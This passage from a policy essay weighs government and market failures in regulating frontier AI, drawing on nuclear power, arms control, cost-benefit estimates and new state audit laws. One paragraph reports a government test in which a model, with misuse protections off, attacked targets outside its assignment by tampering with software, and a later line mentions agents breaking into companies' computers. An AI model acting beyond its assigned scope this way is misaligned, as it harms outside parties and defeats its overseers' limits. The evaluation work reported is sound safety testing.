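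The true share could be higher than 30%, since safety rules also influenced the new design and may have lowered workers' morale. IFP, a Washington think tank that favours faster technological progress, puts more of the blame on regulation. It cites another finding by Eash-Gates and colleagues, that 72% of the cost increase from 1976 to 1987 came from indirect expenses such as engineers and managers, and says most observers attribute the growth in labour costs to regulation. Other causes had little to do with safety rules. The industry built more than 50 different reactor designs, so it had few chances to learn from repetition, and *Energy Realpolitik* (2008) attributes nuclear power's unattractiveness more to cheap oil and gas than to regulation. Regulation clearly made reactors more expensive, but this evidence does not show that it caused most of the increase.

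Organised interests also helped turn governments against nuclear power, as public choice theory would predict. Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, studied what happened after the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986. Fossil fuel companies increased their donations to members of the United States Congress, and members who received more of this money became more likely to vote against nuclear power, a pattern that did not exist before the accident. American newspapers that had carried more fossil fuel advertising printed more articles against nuclear power. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by miners' unions each made about one extra anti-nuclear speech every eight months after Chernobyl, while the average member made one every four years. The sponsored members did not speak more about health or clean air, so a general worry about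 safety probably does not explain the change.

The paper, a preliminary draft, estimates that the slowdown in construction after Chernobyl led to the loss of 318 million years of life worldwide, including 141 million in the United States and 33 million in Britain, because countries burned more fossil fuel, which made the air dirtier. The calculation, as explained in Reason's *Nuclear Energy Prevents Air Pollution and Saves Lives*, is that the world has 389 fewer nuclear plants than it would have had if the earlier trend had continued, and that each plant would have saved more than 800,000 years of life.

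Makarin and colleagues warn against taking the total literally, and it is probably too high. It assumes that countries would have kept building at their old pace, but American costs had been rising for almost two decades by 1986, and Eash-Gates and colleagues date the long pause in American construction from 1979. The total also does not subtract the harm that accidents might have caused at the plants that were never built, because meltdowns are too rare for anyone to estimate this harm reliably.

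Germany offers a cleaner test, since its government closed more than half of the country's nuclear capacity after the 2011 Fukushima accident. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), in *The private and external costs of Germany’s nuclear phase-out*, used hourly power station records to estimate that coal power and imported electricity replaced most of the lost output. They put the cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. The Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year* takes the number in its title from an earlier draft of the paper, which gave a higher total cost. Even at the lower figures, officials would have had to greatly overestimate the danger of an accident to think closing the plants was worthwhile.

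The German closures are an ordinary government failure on a large scale, and they show how a rule can move a danger elsewhere. People still wanted electricity, so other producers supplied it, and some of them did more harm than the closed plants. If one country stopped its frontier developers, customers who still wanted AI could turn to foreign companies that might be less careful. How much work would move depends on whether other countries could supply equally good models and whether they adopted the same rule.

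Another lesson of the nuclear case applies less easily to AI. Because utilities in democracies built few new reactors, they kept old ones running past their planned retirement, and Makarin and colleagues find that older reactors have more accidents. Experts expect between 3 and 60 cases of core damage per 100 million years of operation from the newest reactors, compared with about 1,000 from the previous generation. Stopping construction therefore made the remaining plants more dangerous. A new AI model may also be more reliable than the one it replaces, but its greater capability can make it more dangerous, so keeping the old model in use could be safer.

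Nuclear power and AI also differ in the scale of their worst case. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), a statistical study of nuclear accidents, cites a World Health Organization estimate that air pollution kills 7 million people a year. Caution about nuclear power was harmful partly because the alternative, fossil fuels, was killing people continuously and a meltdown could not kill everyone. Someone who thinks AI could cause extinction can accept that governments overreacted to nuclear accidents and still favour strict rules for AI.

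Supporters of regulation can also claim some success. *Energy Realpolitik* reports that governments tightened safety requirements after the accidents, and that the industry's record became "a stellar example for all industries". After Chernobyl, engineers corrected the flaws in other reactors of the same type. Costly rules can still prevent disasters, but nobody can count any meltdowns that would have happened without them. Makarin and colleagues cite evidence that safety may not require every rule that raises costs. When American states opened their electricity markets to competition in the late 1990s, nuclear plants became more efficient and researchers detected no decline in safety. Those reforms changed how the plants sold power but left the federal safety regulator in place.

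The worst nuclear accident happened at Chernobyl, a plant owned and run by the Soviet government. The reactor had critical design flaws, and its operators were negligent. The government waited 36 hours before telling local residents. More than 500,000 people took part in the emergency response and clean-up, which cost an estimated $68 billion. A public project to build AI would have no shareholders pressing it to release a model early, but its managers might still hide a dangerous fault from their superiors or the public.

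### Nuclear weapons and the treaty

The nuclear arms race is Tabarrok's strongest example of a government failure that raised risk. But governments also tried to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to open their civilian nuclear plants to inspection. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* reports that only North Korea has left the treaty, and that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to its inspections. Inspections make cheating harder to hide and give each country some assurance that its rivals are not cheating.

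Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today. *Durable institution under fire* calls this remarkable and gives the Non-Proliferation Treaty some of the credit, but warns that rivalry among a larger number of great powers could weaken it. The number alone does not prove that the treaty worked, because countries chose whether to join, and some that joined may never have wanted nuclear weapons and would not have built them anyway.

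Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to allow for this by comparing members of the treaty with non-members that had looked equally likely to join. They found, according to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, that a country outside the treaty had a 6.65% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14% for a member. At those rates, about 75% of countries outside the treaty would try to get the weapons at some point over 20 years, compared with about 20% of members.

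That would be a very large effect, although the method cannot fully solve the problem. A government that secretly wants a bomb has every reason to hide it, so two countries that look alike in the data may have quite different intentions. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculate that such hidden differences would have to be large to reverse their finding. Of the 13 statistical studies they reviewed, six linked the treaty to less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. CSIS considers Fuhrmann and Lupu's study the most credible statistical answer so far, but doubts that statistics can settle the question.

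If the treaty worked, it is a counterexample to the view that governments ignore every danger that crosses borders. It offers less hope of restraining the countries that lead in AI, because it let five countries that already had nuclear weapons keep them, while the other members agreed not to acquire them. A similar agreement on AI could stop dozens of countries from building dangerous systems without slowing the race between the leaders.

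### Environmental review

Tabarrok's other case is the National Environmental Policy Act, which has required American federal agencies since 1970 to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. He treats it as the most that campaigners for AI safety could hope for, since the environmental movement won a powerful law that constrained the government itself. He complains that the act now has exemptions for oil and gas but not for solar and wind farms, and for highways but not for high-speed rail. Complying is also much harder for a clean energy startup than for an oil company like Shell.

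In 2020 the White House Council on Environmental Quality found that a full environmental impact statement took four and a half years on average. But the act applies only when a federal agency has to approve, fund or carry out a project, so a solar farm on private land can often avoid it. In 2023, more than fifty years after passing the act, Congress corrected part of the problem by setting a two-year deadline for full statements. Tabarrok does not estimate how much clean energy the act has prevented or how much environmental damage it has averted. His example therefore shows that a law can work against its own purpose, but not that the country would have been better off without this one.

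If an AI licence depended on paperwork, the danger is that an agency might check that a developer had completed a long assessment but pay little attention to whether the model was safe. A review lasting four and a half years would also have taken longer than the period from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to October 2026. Researchers would learn nothing about a model's dangers from the wait.

### Why both markets and governments do too little

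In his Giblin Lecture of May 2026, which the Australian Treasury published, Andrew Leigh gives five reasons why societies spend too little on preventing extinction:

- Future people would lose the most, but they have no say in today's decisions.
- When one country reduces the risk, every country benefits, so each hopes that the others will pay.
- Companies and states gain profit or power from dangerous technologies, while the benefits of safeguards spill over to their rivals.
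- Nobody has a long record of extinctions from which to estimate the risk, so the estimates that guide policy may be too low.
- Politicians get little credit for a disaster that did not happen, and a single voter has little reason to study a problem that one vote will hardly affect.

Leigh describes the probability of extinction, p(A, D), as rising with the stock of dangerous capability, A, and falling with the stock of defensive capacity, D. Dangerous capability includes more powerful and independent AI models. Defensive capacity includes AI safety research, tests of models, and institutions willing to slow a release. A policy can reduce the probability by slowing the growth of A or speeding up the growth of D, and Leigh argues that private incentives mostly reward A.

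Most of his reasons apply to governments as well as companies, so the lecture alone is not enough to decide which should be in charge. But they do not apply with equal force, because the government of a large country has a stronger incentive to prevent harm than a developer that would bear a much smaller share of the loss. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 billion and prevents $100 billion of expected harm, which would fall on countries in proportion to their output. A country with 5% of the world's output would gain only $5 billion, so it leaves the work to others. A country with 25% would gain $25 billion, so it should pay for the safeguard even if nobody else helps.

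The first reason, Tabarrok's point that the harm falls on foreigners and later generations, may also matter less than it seems. Leigh cites the economist Charles Jones, who calculated how much people should spend to reduce existential risk from AI if they care only about those already alive. Some versions of his model justify spending 1% of national output every year, and his main version justifies more than 8%. Leigh compares this with the roughly 4% of output that was worth spending to limit deaths from Covid. If Jones is right, even selfish voters have reason to want far more protection, so Tabarrok's point cannot fully explain governments' neglect.

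Leigh's last reason, that the benefits of prevention are invisible while crises are highly visible, explains more. Governments did too little about pandemics before 2020, when the danger was easy to ignore, and too much about nuclear power after widely publicised accidents. If they followed the same pattern with AI, rules would be weak until the first major accident and clumsy afterwards, with organised groups ready to exploit the public's fear.

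### What governments have done about AI

The European Union has gone furthest in writing binding rules. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the parts of the EU's AI Act that cover general-purpose models, including a duty on developers of the most capable ones to assess and reduce large-scale risks. But the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that a law of July 2026 postponed the duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028.

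Critics can cite the postponement as evidence that officials wrote rules before anyone was ready to apply them, or that they yielded to industry. Supporters can reply that the EU corrected a timetable that would have imposed costs for little benefit. In either case, the postponement is an ordinary government failure or the correction of one. A biased hiring tool can do serious harm, but it is not a catastrophic risk, and the Commission can now enforce the rules that bear most directly on catastrophe.

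The American federal government has changed direction more sharply. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report to the government when they trained models using more than a certain amount of computing power. As the Cato Institute paper recounts, Donald Trump repealed the order about fifteen months later, within days of returning to office in January 2025, and called for a plan to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The repeal should reassure critics who fear that AI rules will become permanent, at least about rules that a president can make alone. But such reversals could also discourage developers from building costly safety programmes, since the rule that justified the expense might not survive the next election.

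In September 2026 Trump moved back towards oversight by signing the White House accord with six technology companies. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) describes commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. According to NDTV Profit's *‘Robust Internal Control’* (2026), nobody can enforce the accord in court, so it is closer to market handling than to government handling. The president's involvement might make breaking a promise more politically damaging, but he could also lose interest in the accord.

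Britain provides the best evidence that a state can be technically competent. Its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, examined OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. In 29.2% of runs in a simulated network, with OpenAI's protections against cyber misuse switched off, the model attacked targets outside its assignment by tampering with software they relied on. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did the same in 6.3% of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

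These tests weaken the general claim that governments lack the skill to understand advanced AI. They also produced a warning from people with no stake in selling the product, which a market might not have done. But testing does not by itself control the dangers it finds. The institute published its results on 28 September, more than three weeks after OpenAI began to release the model, and the British government's *Artificial intelligence update* (2026) of that month listed no bill on frontier AI. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for such a law a week later, in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). Without one, the institute depends largely on companies to give it access and to act on what it finds.

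All these measures are too recent to show whether governments make a catastrophe less likely. If the risk were 1% a year and policy had no effect, the chance of three years without a catastrophe would be about 97%. If policy halved the risk, the chance would be 98.5%. A few years without a catastrophe are therefore almost no evidence either way. People can already observe whether officials meet their own deadlines and find faults that developers missed, and whether developers change anything as a result. So far the EU has missed some deadlines, Britain has found serious faults, and it is unclear how much either has changed what developers do.

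The record on military AI is more worrying, because governments are customers as well as regulators. Tabarrok points to autonomous drones in the wars in Ukraine and Gaza, and to American military contracts with Palantir and Anduril, two companies that sell AI for planning operations and running weapons. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes. Leigh worries that a government with AI far beyond human ability could gain such a large advantage that elections and rival powers would no longer restrain it. He also cites an argument from research on biological weapons that limiting access to materials and knowledge works better against terrorists than against states, since states have the money, staff and secrecy to get around simple controls.

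A drone that chooses its own target is dangerous but does not threaten humanity, and an army may have good reasons to want reliable systems that obey orders. The greater risk is that generals and ministers, like the heads of AI companies, believe a rival will build the most powerful systems if they hold back. A licensing agency could slow private developers but have no authority over its own government's defence ministry.

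## Weighing the two failures against each other

A simple rule can weigh both kinds of government failure, ordinary and risk-raising, against the harm that a policy prevents. Let H be the loss in a catastrophe and Δ the cut in its probability that a real policy achieves. Let δ be the catastrophic risk that the policy adds, and C its ordinary cost, including delay and paperwork. The policy is worth having when:

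(Δ − δ) · H > C

Both Δ and δ describe institutions as they are. If developers would run a test anyway because they fear lawsuits, a law that requires the test has a Δ of zero. If an ideal agency would cut the risk by one percentage point, but a real one has an even chance of matching it or achieving nothing, Δ is half a point.

The table uses invented figures. The policy cuts the risk by 0.5 percentage points and costs $200 billion.

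| Loss in a catastrophe (H) | Risk the policy adds (δ) | Expected gain, (Δ − δ) · H | Gain after the $200 billion cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 trillion | 0.1 points | $400 billion | $200 billion |
| $100 trillion | 0.4 points | $100 billion | −$100 billion |
| $1,000 trillion | 0.4 points | $1 trillion | $800 billion |
| $1,000 trillion | 0.6 points | −$1 trillion | −$1.2 trillion |

If the loss is $100 trillion, the policy is worth its $200 billion cost when it adds 0.1 points of risk, but not when it adds 0.4. If the loss is $1,000 trillion, the policy is worth its cost in both cases, because $200 billion is then small compared with what the policy saves. A policy that adds more risk than it removes fails however large the loss is.

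Very large stakes are therefore a much better reply to complaints about waste and delay than to Tabarrok's stronger claim that government involvement would make the most dangerous parts of AI worse. That claim depends on whether δ exceeds Δ. Neither an advocate's reply that extinction would be infinitely bad nor a critic's total of compliance costs helps settle that question.

A policy can also pass the test and still be worse than another policy. Suppose a milder rule cuts the risk by 0.2 points, adds 0.02 points of new risk and costs $50 billion. With a loss of $100 trillion, its net gain is $130 billion. If the stricter policy adds 0.1 points of risk, it gains $200 billion and is the better choice. If it adds 0.2 points, it gains only $100 billion, so the milder rule is better, although both pass.

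### What averting a catastrophe is worth

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), a draft for a National Bureau of Economic Research conference, estimates how much spending a lower risk would justify, counting only people already alive. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per head. Spread over 20 years, that is about 6% of output a year.

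That sum would be worth paying only to remove the whole risk. Jones's model instead assumes a single 1% risk of extinction at the end of ten years, half of which no amount of spending can remove. Spending one full year's output would remove half of the rest. On these assumptions, the best amount to spend is 15.8% of output every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best amount averaged 8.1% of output, which is the source of the figure Andrew Leigh cites. In about a third of the simulations, the best amount was nothing, because the risk was very small or spending hardly reduced it.

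The 15.8% figure is hard to reconcile with the value of life used to derive it. Ten years of spending at that rate would cost each American about $134,000, but cutting the risk of death by 0.33 percentage points, at $10 million a life, is worth only $33,000. The model seems to compare the lives saved with only one year's cost, although the spending lasts ten. With all ten years counted, the best amount to spend in Jones's main case is zero, and spending is worthwhile only when the risk is above roughly 2.4%.

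The broader argument can still hold after this correction, but only with a higher risk or some concern for future people. Jones cites a survey in which the median AI researcher put the existential risk at 5% or 10%, depending on the question, but those estimates were not limited to the next ten years. At a 5% risk, optimal spending in the corrected model would still be 8 or 9% of output a year. Valuing one future generation as large as the present one would triple what is at stake, making some spending worthwhile even at a 1% risk.

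This calculation depends heavily on how well the government spends the money. If officials wasted 60% of it, the best amount to spend at a 5% risk would fall back to zero. Waste can therefore make a programme not worth funding even when the danger is serious, if the programme reduces that danger only slowly.

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley assess a cheaper programme. They consider nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI together, and define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Using the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates, they calculate that an American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years. They list measures the United States could take for less than $400 billion over the decade, and assume these would cut the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.

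A cut of that size would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation, worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each, the low end of the Department of Transportation's range. Shulman and Thornley assume that the government pays at once and the benefit comes ten years later. Discounting at 7% a year reduces the benefit to $646 billion. This still exceeds the programme's costs, even though they count only American lives. They think a cut of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. With that figure and less cautious assumptions about the value of life and the discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

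The cut of 0.1 points is their own judgement. They claim that, across a great many worlds like this one, the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. They call this a low bar, and it may be, but they admit that experts disagree about what the nuclear measures would do.

Their estimate also has little to do with regulating AI. They itemise roughly $320 billion in costs, of which up to $10 billion would go to research on AI safety and governance. By their method, cutting the risk by less than 0.002 percentage points would be enough to justify that spending. Research grants give officials little power over developers, so they probably add little risk. Requiring a licence to train models could cut the risk by much more, but it could also add more, and a calculation about grants cannot justify it.

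Shulman and Thornley deliberately leave out the enormous number of people who might live later. A government that treated their non-existence as an overwhelming loss would have to demand extreme sacrifices from the living for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would not keep it in office. In the rule, H would be so large that no ordinary cost could count against a policy. Leaving these people out keeps a policy's cost in the comparison and makes the case for action acceptable to people who care only about those now alive.

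Both papers put a price on reducing risk without showing who can do it. Jones writes that the outcome without intervention is "almost certainly Pareto inefficient", meaning that some change could help someone without hurting anyone. Demsetz would have asked whether a real government could make that change. Jones does not assume that it could. He leaves open which policies would help, and mentions a tax on AI chips to pay for safety research as one possibility.

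### The burden of proof

Nobody has reliable figures for Δ and δ, so the outcome of the argument may depend on which side has to prove its case. The economist Oliver Williamson proposed a test he called remediableness. Under this test, people presume that an existing arrangement is efficient unless someone can describe a better feasible alternative and put it into effect with an expected net gain. That gain has to outweigh the money and effort needed to make the change, including the effort of overcoming political opposition.

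Williamson's test turns Demsetz's objection into a rule about who bears the burden of proof. Anyone who wants a new AI agency bears it at first, but it shifts to the critics once a law exists. Illinois now requires audits of large AI developers, so anyone who wants to repeal that law has to show that Illinois would be better off without it.

The presumption in favour of existing arrangements is much more persuasive in a settled industry. If farmers have shared a pasture in the same way for a century, they have probably had many chances to replace the custom and kept it. Frontier AI has no such history, and the models change while the law stays the same, so keeping the old rules does not keep the old level of risk. An arrangement that was adequate for a chatbot in 2023 may be inadequate for the agents that broke into other companies' computers in 2026, and the fact that it lasted those three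 years is very little evidence in its favour.

People who fear extinction often choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. If the worst regulation can do is delay some useful products, and the worst an unregulated race can do is kill everyone, this rule favours regulation however unlikely extinction is.

But regulation may have a catastrophic worst case too, such as a reckless developer in the lead or a permanent tyranny. The rule then gives no reason to prefer either option unless one disaster is clearly worse. It also ignores probability, so a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster counts as much as a one-in-ten chance.

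A better approach is to ask how confident an advocate needs to be that a policy will work. Suppose a policy costs $200 billion whether it works or backfires. If it works, it cuts the risk of catastrophe by 0.5 percentage points and adds 0.1. If it backfires, it cuts the risk by 0.1 points and adds 0.4. If a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, the policy gains $200 billion when it works and loses $500 billion when it backfires, so it is worth trying only if the chance that it works is above 71%. The required chance falls to 46% if a catastrophe would cost $1,000 trillion, and approaches 43% as the loss grows without limit.

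In this example, higher stakes lower the burden on the advocate because the $200 billion matters less by comparison. But even someone who puts no limit on the value of the future needs to think the policy has a reasonable chance of working. How high that chance must be depends on how badly the policy could go wrong. If backfiring raised the risk by 0.8 points on balance, instead of 0.3, the advocate would need a chance of more than two in three, however large the stakes.

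The burden of proof should therefore grow with the powers a policy creates, and be much heavier for a worldwide ban than for published safety tests. Even a ban should not require certainty, because leaving developers alone is also risky.

AI companies hold much of the missing evidence, including what their models can do and which precautions they have taken. Neither Williamson's test nor the worst-case rule gives them a reason to reveal it. Some proposals try to obtain it by combining private inspectors with public authority, and two American states have passed laws that do so in part.

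### Private regulators with public licences

In Hadfield and Clark's plan for licensed private regulators, the main example involving frontier AI is the risk that terrorists might use models to make biological weapons. Every frontier developer would have to hire a licensed company to attack its models and look for ways around their safeguards. Experts chosen by the government would license a company only if its methods justified high confidence that a model would withstand such attacks. Developers could choose the cheapest or quickest licensed regulator, but in theory they could not choose a more lenient one, because all would have to meet the same standard.

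The plan addresses the market failure in research that Arrow described, since a private regulator could earn money by selling better safety tests to every developer. A compulsory standard would also protect a careful developer from losing business to one that skipped testing. The government would need less technical knowledge than if it wrote detailed rules itself, though it would still have to judge the regulators' work.

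Lax licensing is the government failure that the plan invites. A private regulator wants developers' business, so it may help them cheat, and officials may lack the money or the will to stop it. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge this risk, citing the credit rating agencies, which before the 2008 financial crisis had legal protection from liability for bad ratings and no formal government oversight. They also cite the Federal Aviation Administration's supervision of Boeing, which government inspectors had repeatedly called inadequate before the two 737 MAX crashes.

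Frontier AI may be an especially difficult place to start. Hadfield and Clark warn that two or three developers could not support a competitive market of regulators. They also expect a government to find it easier to supervise five or ten regulators than a thousand companies, but this advantage disappears if there are only five or ten companies. Officials could judge a regulator of self-driving cars by counting crashes, but a careless regulator of catastrophic risk would probably have a perfect record until a catastrophe happened. Officials would have to test its methods directly, which requires much of the expertise that the plan was supposed to let them do without.

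The evidence for the plan comes from other industries. In *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, Hadfield and Freedman point to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that oversees thousands of American brokerage firms under the supervision of a federal agency, which shows that such an arrangement can last. But brokers' customers can often tell when they have lost money and complain, while people outside an AI company may not notice that a safeguard is missing. Some of the plan's supporters also have a stake in it. Jack Clark works for Anthropic, and Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, which campaigns for licensed AI verifiers.

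### California's voluntary verifiers

California's SB 813, which became law on 9 September 2026, resembles this plan but leaves out its central requirement. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to set criteria by January 2028 for "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. But it expressly does not require any developer to hire one, so a developer that expects a bad result can choose not to.

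Earlier versions of the law were more ambitious. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of one early version, names Fathom as the bill's source and describes a new state commission on AI standards. The California State Assembly's *SB 813*, an analysis of another, mentions audits against an "advanced safety standard". The final law has neither the commission nor the standard.

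What remains could help with an information problem. Customers, insurers and courts cannot easily tell a careful developer from a careless one, so careful developers get too little reward. A credible verifier could tell the two apart. If large customers or insurers began to insist on verification, developers would have a commercial reason to seek it, even without a legal duty.

The verifier's incentives are a weakness. The law lets a verifier take payment from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. A verifier known for harsh findings could still lose customers. The agency can withdraw a verifier's status for a conflict of interest or incompetence, but it must also convene working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies. These engineers have useful knowledge, but also an interest in criteria their employers can easily meet. The law requires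 the groups to include safety experts too, which may help.

If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under SB 813's standards is relevant to the case but does not settle it. Some of the law's supporters would like it to go further. Hadfield and Freedman describe an Ohio bill that would do so. A developer that submitted to verification would be presumed to have taken reasonable care, and the victim would have to overcome that presumption.

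That presumption could reduce the care it is meant to reward. If a developer expects to pay $1 billion in damages and the presumption would halve the victims' chance of winning, verification would save the developer $500 million even if the verifier found nothing to fix. A precaution that would have saved it $600 million in damages would then save only $300 million. The presumption makes sense if the verifier catches enough dangers to make up for this, but a legislature under pressure from developers might grant it before anyone knows whether the verifier does.

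AB 1405, which became law on the same day, deals with the quality of the auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must open a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, unregistered auditors may not sell or conduct covered audits. Registered auditors may not seek a job with a company while auditing it, or audit a company in which they have an interest that could impair their judgement. Anyone can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register.

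The law addresses a familiar market failure, in which buyers who cannot judge an audit may pay for a worthless one. A developer buying an audit may even prefer a worthless one, so the rules on independence are probably more useful than the register. Registration could also create a government failure by keeping out small auditors while giving weak ones an official number to advertise. The summary mentions no examination of an auditor's technical skill.

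Neither Californian law has been in force long enough to produce evidence about safety, and the main duties do not begin for another one to two years. The only available figures are for cost. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reports that the state agency expected to spend $5 million to $10 million a year on an earlier version of the register. That is trivial compared with the cost of a catastrophe, so ordinary cost is not a serious argument against the law. The open question is whether better-behaved auditors would find dangers that developers missed.

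### Illinois's yearly audits

Illinois made audits compulsory when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in early July 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must hire an independent third party to audit its compliance with the law every year. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the earlier frontier AI laws of California and New York do not require such audits, although all three laws require developers to disclose information about their safety practices.

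The Illinois law takes effect in January 2027, but the audits begin a year later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) predicts that the three states' laws will work as a national standard, since developers will offer the same models everywhere. If so, the Illinois law would reduce one competitive pressure, because no large developer could gain an advantage over its American rivals by refusing an audit, as it could under SB 813. But the law does not limit how fast developers work, so they would continue to race each other.

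The revenue threshold spares small companies the cost of audits, which addresses the complaint that regulation protects established firms. But it also exempts some of the developers least able to pay for an accident. A startup could raise billions from investors and train a powerful model before it had much revenue. Its investors might give it time to be careful, but if they wanted a finished model as soon as possible, nobody would audit the company.

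The penalties are small for the companies the law does cover. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Anthropic, with reported revenue of more than $65 billion a year, takes in $3 million in less than half an hour. A fine of that size would not persuade a developer to adopt the $3 billion precaution in the earlier example. Bad publicity after a failed audit might be more persuasive, particularly if it reached customers or insurers.

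Like environmental reviews, the audits could become mere paperwork. They have not begun, so there are no results to show how often this will happen.

If audits cost the industry $100 million a year and a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, the audits would be worthwhile under the decision rule if they cut the yearly risk, on balance, by more than 0.0001 percentage points. That threshold is so low that the cost hardly matters. False confidence is the more important danger. If officials or customers relaxed their own checks because a developer had passed its audit, much as investors relied on the rating agencies before 2008, the audits could add more risk than they removed. Auditors could make that mistake less likely by reporting what their tests could not detect as well as what they found.
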